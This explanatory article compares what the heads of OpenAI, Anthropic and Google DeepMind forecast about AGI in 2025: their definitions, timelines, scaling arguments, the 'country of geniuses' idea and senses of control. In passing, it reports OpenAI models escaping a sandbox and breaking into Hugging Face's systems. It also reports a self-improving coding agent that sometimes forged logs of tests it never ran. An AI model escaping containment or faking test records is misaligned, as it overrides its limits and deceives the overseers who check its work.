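# What the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind forecast about AGI in 2025, and who keeps control in the futures they describe

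## Who made these forecasts, and what did they mean by AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all mental work. In 2025 the heads of three companies trying to build it, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, said publicly that it was years rather than decades away. Each also described a richer and healthier world that could follow.

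Their companies are frontier labs, firms that train the most capable AI models. Training takes enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most of this work) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Few organisations can pay for that, which is one reason the opinions of three executives get so much attention. They know the technology first-hand and decide much of what happens to it next, but they also have products to sell. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei conceded that AI companies praising the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists".

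### The three companies

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a research lab. In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) recalled that the founders had no idea they would have to build a product company or need so much capital. OpenAI became a product company with ChatGPT, a chatbot it released in November 2022, which more than 300 million people used every week by January 2025. It sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and charges developers for access to the models behind it. In its Charter, which predates these products, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. Altman (2025) went further in *The Gentle Singularity* that June, calling OpenAI a superintelligence research company "before anything else".

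Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience, and later at OpenAI, before co-founding Anthropic. The company sells Claude, a family of language models, along with tools such as Claude Code, which writes software. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that Anthropic makes no image models and puts everything into coding and language. Anthropic presents itself as preoccupied with danger, and it does a lot of research on reducing the risks of AI. Amodei, who rejects the label "doomer", says the risks are all that stands between humanity and a very good future, so working on them makes the most difference.

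Hassabis was a chess prodigy, then a video game developer and later a neuroscientist. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and still runs it. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts proteins' three-dimensional shapes. He recalled in a conversation at Stanford in June 2026, which McDowell (2026) introduced, that he had once told puzzled investors his plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He was thinking mainly of science and medicine for the second step, and DeepMind did give away AlphaFold's predictions for about 200 million proteins. DeepMind's other work is more commercial. Its Gemini models power Google's search engine, chatbot and coding tools, and Google sells AI services to businesses and governments.

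### Where they set out their views

Most of what follows comes from a handful of texts:

- October 2024: Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, on what AI could do for health, poverty, government and work if things go well.
- 5 January 2025: Altman's *Reflections*, on OpenAI's history and its turn towards superintelligence.
- February 2025: Altman's *Three Observations*, on the economics of AI and what cheap AI might do to society.
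- February 2025: Amodei's statement on the AI Action Summit in Paris, which Anthropic published.
- Spring 2025: Hassabis's interview with Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, for TIME magazine.
- June 2025: Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, on the 2030s.
- December 2025: Hassabis's interview with Axios, which ran as *"Transformative" AGI is on the horizon, DeepMind's Hassabis says*.

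Amodei's essay belongs on a list for 2025 because much of the language used that year came from it. In the essay he summed up the AI he expected as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the phrase in the Paris statement. The phrase was still in use in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on his follow-up essay, "The Adolescence of Technology".

Hassabis wrote nothing comparable in 2025, so his views are harder to establish. They come from interviews, where someone else chooses the questions and an editor trims the answers. When Perrigo asked how the wealth from AI would reach people who did not own any, Hassabis replied that he had not spent much time on the question and probably should. Amodei had at least gone through several possible arrangements for an economy without human workers, though he said each had problems. Hassabis has worked towards AGI for decades,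 so this difference does not prove that he has thought less about AGI in general, but he has written less about its social consequences. That began to change in September 2026, when he signed an essay with Shane Legg and James Manyika to introduce the DeepMind Institute, a new venue for essays on AGI and its consequences.

### Four definitions

All this would be easier to compare if the three men were forecasting the same thing. They use the following definitions:

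| Whose definition | What counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, in its Charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| Altman, in *Three Observations* | a system that can "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields" |
| Amodei, who writes of "powerful AI" | AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks and runs in millions of copies |
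| Hassabis, to Perrigo | a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have |

Altman's February 2025 definition is much looser than the Charter's. He dropped the requirement of autonomy, replaced "outperform" with "human level", and replaced most paid work with "many fields". The words "increasingly complex" also set no fixed threshold, so two people could disagree about whether a system qualifies without either being wrong. Altman acknowledged this in the same sentence, calling AGI a weakly defined term. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses another definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

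For some years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, stood to lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved it. TIME reported in January 2025 that their secret contract defined AGI as a system that could earn the maximum profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, then $100 billion. Altman added a footnote to *Three Observations* saying that his wording had no bearing on the deal. By September 2026 the contract no longer depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. When reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the company was formally declaring that it had, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

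Amodei avoids the term "AGI" because he finds it imprecise and loaded with science fiction and hype. He prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". His definition of powerful AI is more exact, and in most respects more demanding, than anything Altman offered in 2025. But it doesn't require a body, as long as the AI can direct laboratory equipment or robots through a computer.

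Hassabis has the strictest standard for creativity. His test is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information that Einstein had. He told Perrigo that he expected AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, fairly soon, but this would not meet his standard because he thought AI still couldn't pose questions that deep itself. He also complained that others had watered down the definition of AGI, and suggested that they did so partly to raise money. He said his own definition had been consistent, which is broadly fair, though it has changed a little. At Davos in January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that an AGI would also need physical intelligence, of the sort that athletes have. When he shortened his forecast later that year, he still proposed the Einstein test, but *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now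 Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarised his definition as human-level cognition across "a broad range" of abilities, which is milder than any of the standards above.

In *Three Observations*, Altman asked readers to imagine an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own. It could do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience does at a top company, on jobs lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of human supervision, would be strangely bad at some things, and would not have the biggest new ideas. He then asked readers to imagine a million of these agents, and more like them in every field of knowledge work.

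Altman did not say whether that would be AGI. It plausibly would be under his own February wording, since the agents would work at human level in many fields. It would not meet the Charter's definition, because agents that need so much supervision are hardly "highly autonomous", and they would match experienced staff without outperforming them. They would also fall far short of Amodei's Nobel Prize winners and fail Hassabis's test, which requires big new ideas.

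VentureBeat (2025) reported that Altman told Bloomberg AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Hassabis told Perrigo that it was maybe five to ten years off. If Altman's agents are widespread in the world's offices in 2028 and no machine rivals Einstein until 2033, both men could claim to have been right. Two forecasts of AGI may therefore differ because the forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving or because they define AGI differently, and it is often hard to tell how much each contributes. Asked about his rivals' shorter forecasts, Hassabis answered that it depended "partially" on the definition.

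The line between AGI and superintelligence has also blurred. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term "superintelligence" in a 2014 book, used it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Kantrowitz suggested that a machine able to do everything on Hassabis's list would already be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because Einstein had a human brain. For him, superintelligence starts with things no person can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. Kantrowitz also told him that Altman wished everyone would agree the world had already "whooshed by" AGI and move on to talking about superintelligence. Hassabis objected that AGI should not become a marketing term.

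Other researchers define AGI differently. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser spoke to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of tasks. On that view, a machine can be general while still being rather poor at most things. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term long before the companies did, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need. No announcement seems likely to settle this argument, and a forecast of AGI is best read together with its author's definition.

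### Three senses of control

"Control" is also ambiguous. Most discussion of it starts from alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, its users or society want. Altman's example of misalignment, in *The Gentle Singularity*, is the social media feed, whose algorithm is very good at keeping people scrolling by serving their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. He defined solving alignment as getting AI to act on what "we collectively really want" over the long term. That definition combines an engineering problem with a political one. Engineers might learn to make an AI do exactly as it is told without anyone having worked out who "we" are. It helps to separate three questions.

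Technical control is the ability to direct, correct or stop the AI. Hassabis had this in mind when he asked how people could "stay in charge" of systems that improve themselves. In an example of this control failing, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Fried wrote that people voiced stronger worries about the pace of AI afterwards.

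"Control by whom" refers to which people or institutions hold that technical control, and who can replace them. When Hassabis joined Google, he obtained a pledge that it would never use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. Ten years later, Perrigo recounts, the pledge was gone and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the militaries of the United States and Israel. Hassabis denied having compromised and said that the world had become more dangerous. The decision changed who could use the AI and for what, without making the AI any less obedient. In April 2026, Altman raised the same issue on a larger scale in *Our principles*, writing that either a small handful of companies would hold power through superintelligence or people would hold it in a decentralised way, and that he much preferred the latter.

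Public influence is the ability of people who neither own nor run the AI to shape the economy, the state and the culture. Striking workers, for example, have leverage because their employer or government needs the work done. Perrigo suggested to Hassabis that Western democracy came about largely because citizens could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI might take away both powers. This could happen even if the AI obeyed every instruction and an elected government gave the instructions, because people have no leverage in a strike if nobody needs their work. Altman expressed a similar worry in *Three Observations*, writing that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention.

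## When did each leader expect AGI, and why?

Altman sounded the most certain of the three in 2025 and gave the fewest dates. In *Reflections*, on 5 January, he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". VentureBeat pointed out that the post had no timeline for AGI; his remark about Trump's term came from the Bloomberg interview. The post's only dated forecast was that AI agents might start to "join the workforce" during 2025 and make a real difference to what companies produce. Later that month, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already reached AGI, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman was telling fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold. Fortune also cited his earlier suggestion that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away (three thousand days is a little over eight years).

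Altman was more specific in June. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that agents that do real cognitive work had already arrived in 2025, that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. His confidence drops with each year. He also wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, but he didn't tie that or AGI to any of these years. The dated claims are easier to check, but they are still vague, since a "novel insight" could be a small lemma or a new theory of physics.

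Amodei did name years, but he hedged them differently almost every time. In October 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. In January 2025 he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's Paris statement, published in February, predicted that the country of geniuses would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly no later than 2030. In March he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that it would take two, three or maybe four years. He put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent, and added that the technology might stop advancing and people might laugh at him for the next ten years.

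These statements don't quite fit together. Amodei used both "possibly" and "most likely" within a few weeks, and "possibly" is much weaker. Four years from March 2025 is March 2029. If he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance of missing that date, partly because progress might stop, it is hard to see how he could be almost certain about 2030. The fairest reading is probably that he leaned towards 2027, with perhaps a one in four chance of being badly wrong. In January 2026, Amodei (2026) still held in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further out.

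Hassabis's forecast barely changed during 2025. He expected no lab to reach AGI that year, according to Kantrowitz's (2025) *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. In the spring he told Perrigo that AGI was maybe five to ten years away, but that he wouldn't be surprised if it came sooner. In June he considered DeepMind "dead on track" to possibly build it in five to ten years, according to Burleigh's (2025) *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*. In July he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50 percent, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. In September he again said five to ten years, in an All-In Summit interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025).

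Hassabis's July figure, a 50 percent chance by 2030, put his halfway point at the near end of his range. Anyone who took "five to ten years" to mean 2032 would have thought him more cautious than he was. The figure also narrows the gap between him and Amodei, whose forecast was roughly 75 percent by early 2029, and Hassabis was forecasting something that met a stricter test of creativity. An older DeepMind prediction also pointed to 2030. When Hassabis and Shane Legg were starting the company in 2010, Legg extrapolated the growth of compute and the improvement of algorithms and predicted that AGI would take about 20 years. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Hassabis was saying four years or sooner, which still means 2030 at the latest.

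### Altman's three observations

Altman set out his economic reasoning in *Three Observations*. His first observation was that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The main resources are training compute, data, and the compute the model uses when it answers. Under this relationship, each equal step up in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor.

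Altman didn't give a base for the logarithm, but if it were ten, each additional unit of capability would take ten times the resources. A company that had spent $100 million on a model would then need $100 billion, a thousand times as much, for one that was three units better. The relationship implies steeply diminishing returns, but Altman presented it as good news because it appears that anyone who keeps spending keeps getting "continuous and predictable gains".

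Scaling laws provide good but limited evidence for this observation. They are measured regularities by which models improve predictably as compute and data grow, and Altman wrote that they hold over many orders of magnitude. But in the original work, researchers measured how well a model predicts text. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so the step from better prediction to "intelligence" is less exact than the mathematics makes it look.

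Altman's second observation was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As an example, he said that the price per token, a fragment of text by which AI companies charge, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in mid-2024. A tenfold yearly fall would come to only about 32-fold over 18 months. Prices are also an imperfect guide to costs, since a company can cut its prices to win customers. Amodei said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was priced about ten times lower than the original GPT-4, which came out 15 months earlier, and did better on almost all benchmarks. That is a fall of roughly sixfold a year. Both men describe a very fast fall, but the exact rate depends on which models are compared.

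The falling cost of use makes the first observation less daunting. But if the cost of training fell as fast, a model that would cost a thousand times today's budget would come within that budget in three years, which raises the question of why a company wouldn't wait.

Altman's answer is his third observation, that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. In the example above, three more units of capability cost a thousand times as much. If a model's value doubled with each unit, the better model would be worth only eight times as much, and investors would stop funding it. If value grew tenfold with each unit, it would just keep up with cost. Super-exponential growth means that the multiplier keeps rising, so value eventually overtakes cost, whatever fixed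 multiple cost grows by.

The case for spending therefore rests on the third observation, which Altman supported least, with no figures or studies. A small improvement in AI could sometimes add a lot of value. An AI that can almost run a research project alone is still only a good assistant, while a slightly better one might replace the whole team. But this example would only explain a jump in value at one threshold, and Altman was asserting a general rule. Value to society also differs from returns to investors. If prices fall tenfold a year, as Altman claimed in his second observation, customers will get much of the value, which he wants, and AI companies will have to pay bills a thousand times larger out of what remains.

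None of this gives a date for AGI, because Altman did not estimate how many units of capability separate today's models from it.

### Amodei's extrapolation

Amodei came closer to arguing for a particular date. He and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, while they still worked at OpenAI. In the DeepSeek essay he explained these laws with made-up figures. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, which is the same logarithmic relationship that Altman described.

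Amodei added that researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same money, which he called shifting the curve. If somebody doubles the efficiency of training, the model that solves 40 percent of tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Most of these improvements are small, around 1.2-fold, but occasionally a lab finds a tenfold one. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms raised efficiency about 1.68-fold a year. By 2025 he guessed the gain was about fourfold a year, including hardware and other efficiencies. He also argued that companies put all of these savings into smarter models and then spend more. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the amount they were willing to spend had been rising roughly tenfold a year.

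Together, the two rates increase the effective resources behind the best models fortyfold a year. At that pace, the thousandfold increase in the earlier example, worth three units of capability, would take a little under two years. With the efficiency gains alone, it would take five. This calculation is crude, but it shows why someone who trusts the trends expects so much progress so soon.

The forecast is also vulnerable because spending on training can't keep growing tenfold a year for long. Amodei said in March 2025 that the industry was getting to models that cost $10 billion to train. Two more years of tenfold growth would raise that to a trillion dollars, which no company could afford. A forecast of 2026 or 2027 is therefore partly a bet that AI will become good enough before companies run short of money.

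He also wrote that companies sometimes change what they are scaling up. Until 2023 it was mainly pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of internet text. In 2024 they began to put more into reinforcement learning, which trains a model to reason in steps by rewarding it for reaching right answers. Amodei wrote that companies were still spending so little on this second stage that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Three more tenfold increases would bring spending to $1 billion. This gave him a reason to expect rapid progress for a while even if pretraining slowed down.

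Amodei also appealed to his own record. He recalled that in 2019, when models could barely produce a coherent paragraph, he and his colleagues predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars, help people write code and talk like human beings. He argued that the same trends now pointed to models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields. His record deserves some weight, because most people found the earlier forecast far-fetched and it had come true by 2025. But he didn't explain how he knew when those trends would reach Nobel level. He also noted that reinforcement learning had brought its large gains on "select, objectively measurable tasks" such as mathematics and coding competitions. The powerful AI he described would also have to write extremely good novels, and it is much less obvious how to reward a model for that.

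Amodei's last argument is that progress should speed up beyond the old trend if AI writes the software used to build better AI. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. By January 2026 he thought AI-written code was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work, and that the current generation of AI might be one or two years from building the next by itself.

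The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research, though. If writing code takes a third of a project's time, automating all of it makes the project only one and a half times as fast. Amodei conceded that human programmers would still need to specify what they were making, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure, but he said AI would eventually take over these "little islands" of human work. His forecast depends more on how quickly that happens than on the 90 percent figure.

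### What Hassabis thought was missing

Hassabis believed in scaling too. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that there was plenty of room left to scale pretraining, post-training and the computation models use to answer. But he put the odds that this would be enough at about "50/50", and said that was why DeepMind put roughly half its resources into new ideas. By September he was leaning towards the view that scaling would not be enough. He told the All-In Summit that, if he had to bet, one or two breakthroughs were still missing and would come over the next five years or so. He named three weaknesses that they would have to fix.

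The most important was creativity, which his Einstein test is meant to detect. He now proposed a version that a lab could run, in which a model is trained only on what people had written by 1901 to see whether it comes up with special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. Hassabis's other test was whether an AI could invent a board game as good as Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had already beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, partly with a move that experts had never considered.

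Consistency was next. He called his competitors' talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense, because models with some PhD-level abilities still made simple mistakes in high-school maths if somebody phrased the question a certain way. To test for consistency, he would try a system on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then give a few hundred of the world's top experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw.

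The third was continual learning, the ability to learn new things after training has finished. No model could yet learn a job by doing it, as a new employee does.

In an interview that January he had instead listed reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. The two lists overlap, since an AI that keeps learning needs lasting memory, but he seems to have been describing weaknesses more than identifying their causes. He never explained which breakthrough would fix which weakness, or why AGI would need one or two breakthroughs rather than five. His tests are much more concrete than his account of what is missing, and are probably the more useful part of his forecast.

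He was also more doubtful about the feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves computer code, had found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that AI models perform constantly. Hassabis said it did well when people gave it a very specific goal, but an instruction such as "make a better version of yourself" was too vague for it. It made incremental improvements, and he doubted that it could have made a leap such as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. In April he had told Perrigo that an automated researcher able to contribute meaningfully to AI research was still a few years away.

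### Where the three disagreed

Amodei and Hassabis both counted on new ideas as well as bigger computers, so they disagreed less about scaling than is usually said. Amodei expected a steady supply of new ideas, including changes as large as the move to reinforcement learning, and treated that supply as part of the trend. Hassabis expected the missing breakthroughs to arrive within about five years. Their disagreement is about whether the remaining ideas are the kind that frontier labs find every year or the kind that turns up once a decade. A trend line can't settle this, because it averages over both. Altman was the least worried about missing ideas. He wrote in June that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", and that the insights behind OpenAI's existing models would take it very far.

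They differed more over how AI would speed up its own development. Altman said people were already using AI to do AI research faster, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and mentioned scientists who said they had become two or three times more productive. He also expected AI's earnings to pay for more data centres, and robots eventually to build more robots. His more dramatic claims were conditional, such as that progress would obviously be quite different if AI could do a decade's research in a year. Amodei expected AI to be able to improve itself without human help within a few years. Hassabis thought this might need an advance nobody had made, and wasn't sure it was even desirable.

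Some evidence came in the middle of the year from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experiment by the AI researcher Jeff Clune and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which Kahn (2025) described in *Past the event horizon?*. A coding agent read the logs of its performance on a benchmark, proposed one change to its own code, made the change and took the test again. The system archived working versions, including those that scored worse, so that it could go back and try another route. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a common test of programming, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On another test, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, compared with 16 percent for the best agent designed by people.

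Kahn took this as a sign that Altman might be right, and it does show that a self-improvement loop can work. But the agent rewrote only the software around a language model, not the model itself. It was also trying to raise a score, the sort of specific goal that Hassabis agreed AI could handle. It sometimes cheated by forging logs of tests it had never run.

### What the doubters said

In January 2025 the most common doubt was that scaling had stopped working. Windows Central contrasted Altman's confidence with reports that progress was stalling because labs lacked high-quality text to train on. Hassabis told Fridman that he wasn't very worried about the shortage, because labs had enough real data to build simulations that could generate more, as long as the generated data resembled real data. In September he denied that progress was flattening and said that DeepMind wasn't "seeing that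 internally", a claim outsiders couldn't check.

The Chinese company DeepSeek raised another doubt that month, about whether AI companies needed such enormous budgets. It released models close to the American ones and reported a training cost of only $6 million, and the share price of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, fell by about 17 percent. Amodei replied that DeepSeek was roughly where the trend predicted. He estimated that costs were falling about fourfold a year and that DeepSeek's model was about half as good on the scaling curve as American models from the year before, so a cost eight times lower would be normal. He put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, which is consistent with his arithmetic, though he was also defending his own industry's spending.

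Amodei later answered the "hitting a wall" stories in general terms, writing that what AI could do had shown a "smooth, unyielding increase" behind the swings in public mood. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on the industry, objected that this reinterprets the scaling laws the way people reinterpreted Moore's law, the old rule about the steady doubling of transistors on computer chips, so that it would still hold. The complaint is reasonable, because if a new method can always take over when the old one stops working as well, it is hard to say what would show that the trend had ended. Amodei did make his forecast conditional. In the passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted, he wrote that if the exponential continued, "which is not certain", AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Most of the disagreement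 is about whether it will continue. Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, is among those who expected a longer wait, of more than ten years, according to Lockwood.

Other critics questioned the leaders' motives. Kahn reported that people on social media accused Altman of "shameless hype" after *The Gentle Singularity*. Short timelines suit a company that needs to raise money, and Altman's third observation is, in effect, an argument for investing exponentially more in companies like his. Amodei used his 2026–2027 date to argue for strict controls on chip exports to China. He cited national security, but the controls would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

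Hassabis also had an interest in a longer forecast, since one in which AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs flatters DeepMind. He told Fridman that he quite liked it "when the terrain gets harder", because DeepMind was better placed than its rivals to make new discoveries. He estimated that Google's labs had produced 80 to 90 percent of the breakthroughs behind modern AI.

All this is a reason to read the hedges closely and to prefer evidence that outsiders can check, but it doesn't show that the dates were wrong. Executives would try to raise as much money as possible whether they believed AGI was two years away or only wanted investors to believe it.

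## What is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter"?

Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 was for something he had described in unusual detail. In his October 2024 essay, Amodei gave "powerful AI" six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
2. It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, such as text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
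3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together on one, as people do.

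This is the AI that he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Most of the list describes an extremely good remote worker. The word "country" refers to the number of copies. Training a model takes an enormous number of chips for months, but running one copy takes only a tiny share of them, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run a great many copies. Amodei thought the clusters of chips he expected by about 2027 could run millions of copies.

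The speed was the least speculative part of Amodei's description. He based it on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. A person needs a minute or two to read a page, so 10 to 100 times human speed fairly described existing AI. Larger models run more slowly, but better chips speed them up, and he noted that the two effects had roughly cancelled out so far.

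### How many workers is that?

One million copies working ten times as fast as people, the bottom of Amodei's speed range, would do the work of ten million people. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while software can run for all 168, which multiplies the total by 4.2. The copies would therefore match 42 million full-time employees, about one for every person in Canada. At a hundred times human speed, they would match 420 million.

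In January 2026, Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses. He counted speed separately, adding that the country could take ten cognitive actions for every one that humans take. At that speed, and running around the clock, 50 million copies would do the work of about 2.1 billion full-time workers. But his numbers were illustrative. He introduced the 50 million with the word "say", and in the same sentence as the tenfold advantage he wrote that AI could work hundreds of times faster than humans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reported the figure under a headline that went beyond what Amodei wrote by giving every AI cluster the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

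All these figures measure labour, and output doesn't rise in proportion to labour. Suppose a biologist spends a week designing an experiment and then waits three weeks for cells to grow. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster could finish the design in an hour or two, but the cells wouldn't grow any faster, so the project would still take about three weeks instead of four. A million copies could run a million such experiments at once if they had a million incubators, but each experiment would take just as long. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, so asking more of them for ideas may mostly produce the same ideas.

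Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that in AI research, a lab must divide its compute between running the copies and testing their ideas. If those ideas are no better than the best human researchers' ideas, the lab should run no copies and use the compute for experiments. This assumes the lab already has more good ideas than it can test, which is plausible at a frontier lab but not in every science.

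Counting copies also assumes that each one can do a whole job. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) roughly estimated that OpenAI already had enough compute in October 2025 to run tens of millions of "digital workers", but only on a narrow set of tasks. That is as many workers as a country might have, but they couldn't do most of what people do at work.

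Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives figures from inside the company, which had handed much of its work to AI. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. When it polled 130 employees from its research teams that March, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It also warned that human review would become the bottleneck if people couldn't check code as quickly as AI wrote it. A similar bottleneck had already appeared in cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in a few weeks and the difficulty became fixing them fast enough.

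AI agents did much better on a research problem with a clear score. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and recovered 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97 percent. They used a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times the researchers' total, and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

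Even a small fraction of the country would be a large AI research workforce. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of human researchers have driven AI progress so far. If only one in a hundred of the 42 million worked on AI, there would be 420,000 of them, each surpassing a Nobel Prize winner. The essay argues that this many AI workers should speed up AI research substantially, but that runaway progress might not follow, for example because AI could unexpectedly plateau at around human level.

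### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei didn't expect output to rise in step with the number of geniuses either. He rejected the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within seconds or days, and also the opposite idea, that better-than-human intelligence would add very little because data and social factors would limit progress. He credited the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising the second idea as a serious concern, though he doubted they fully believed it.

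Amodei's own view borrows from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much if it has run out of planes. Economists call the benefit of adding one more pilot the marginal return to labour. Amodei wanted people to think about marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the blog that Cowen co-writes, quotes this passage.

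Amodei named several things that could limit even a very intelligent worker. The outside world is slow, since cells and animals run at a fixed speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubted that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. Human institutions and habits also change slowly. He thought that regulation or misplaced fear had held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. Finally, nobody can get around physical limits such as the speed of light.

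The fifth is intrinsic complexity, which is easiest to see in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast grows tenfold every week, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately makes the forecast useful for only three more weeks. An enormous increase in computing power therefore extends forecasts only slightly further into the future.

Amodei expected these limits to hold AI back at first, but he thought it would increasingly find ways around all of them except the laws of physics. For example, AI might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help improve the system of clinical trials.

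His best-known number comes from applying this to biology. He estimated that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring living things or intervening in them. He thought smarter researchers would make these discoveries much faster, partly because the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time.

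From this he guessed that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. The cures and longer lives he promised depend on this guess. The tenfold figure is hard to check, and hindsight probably makes it seem more plausible than it is, since a discovery looks easier once somebody has made it.

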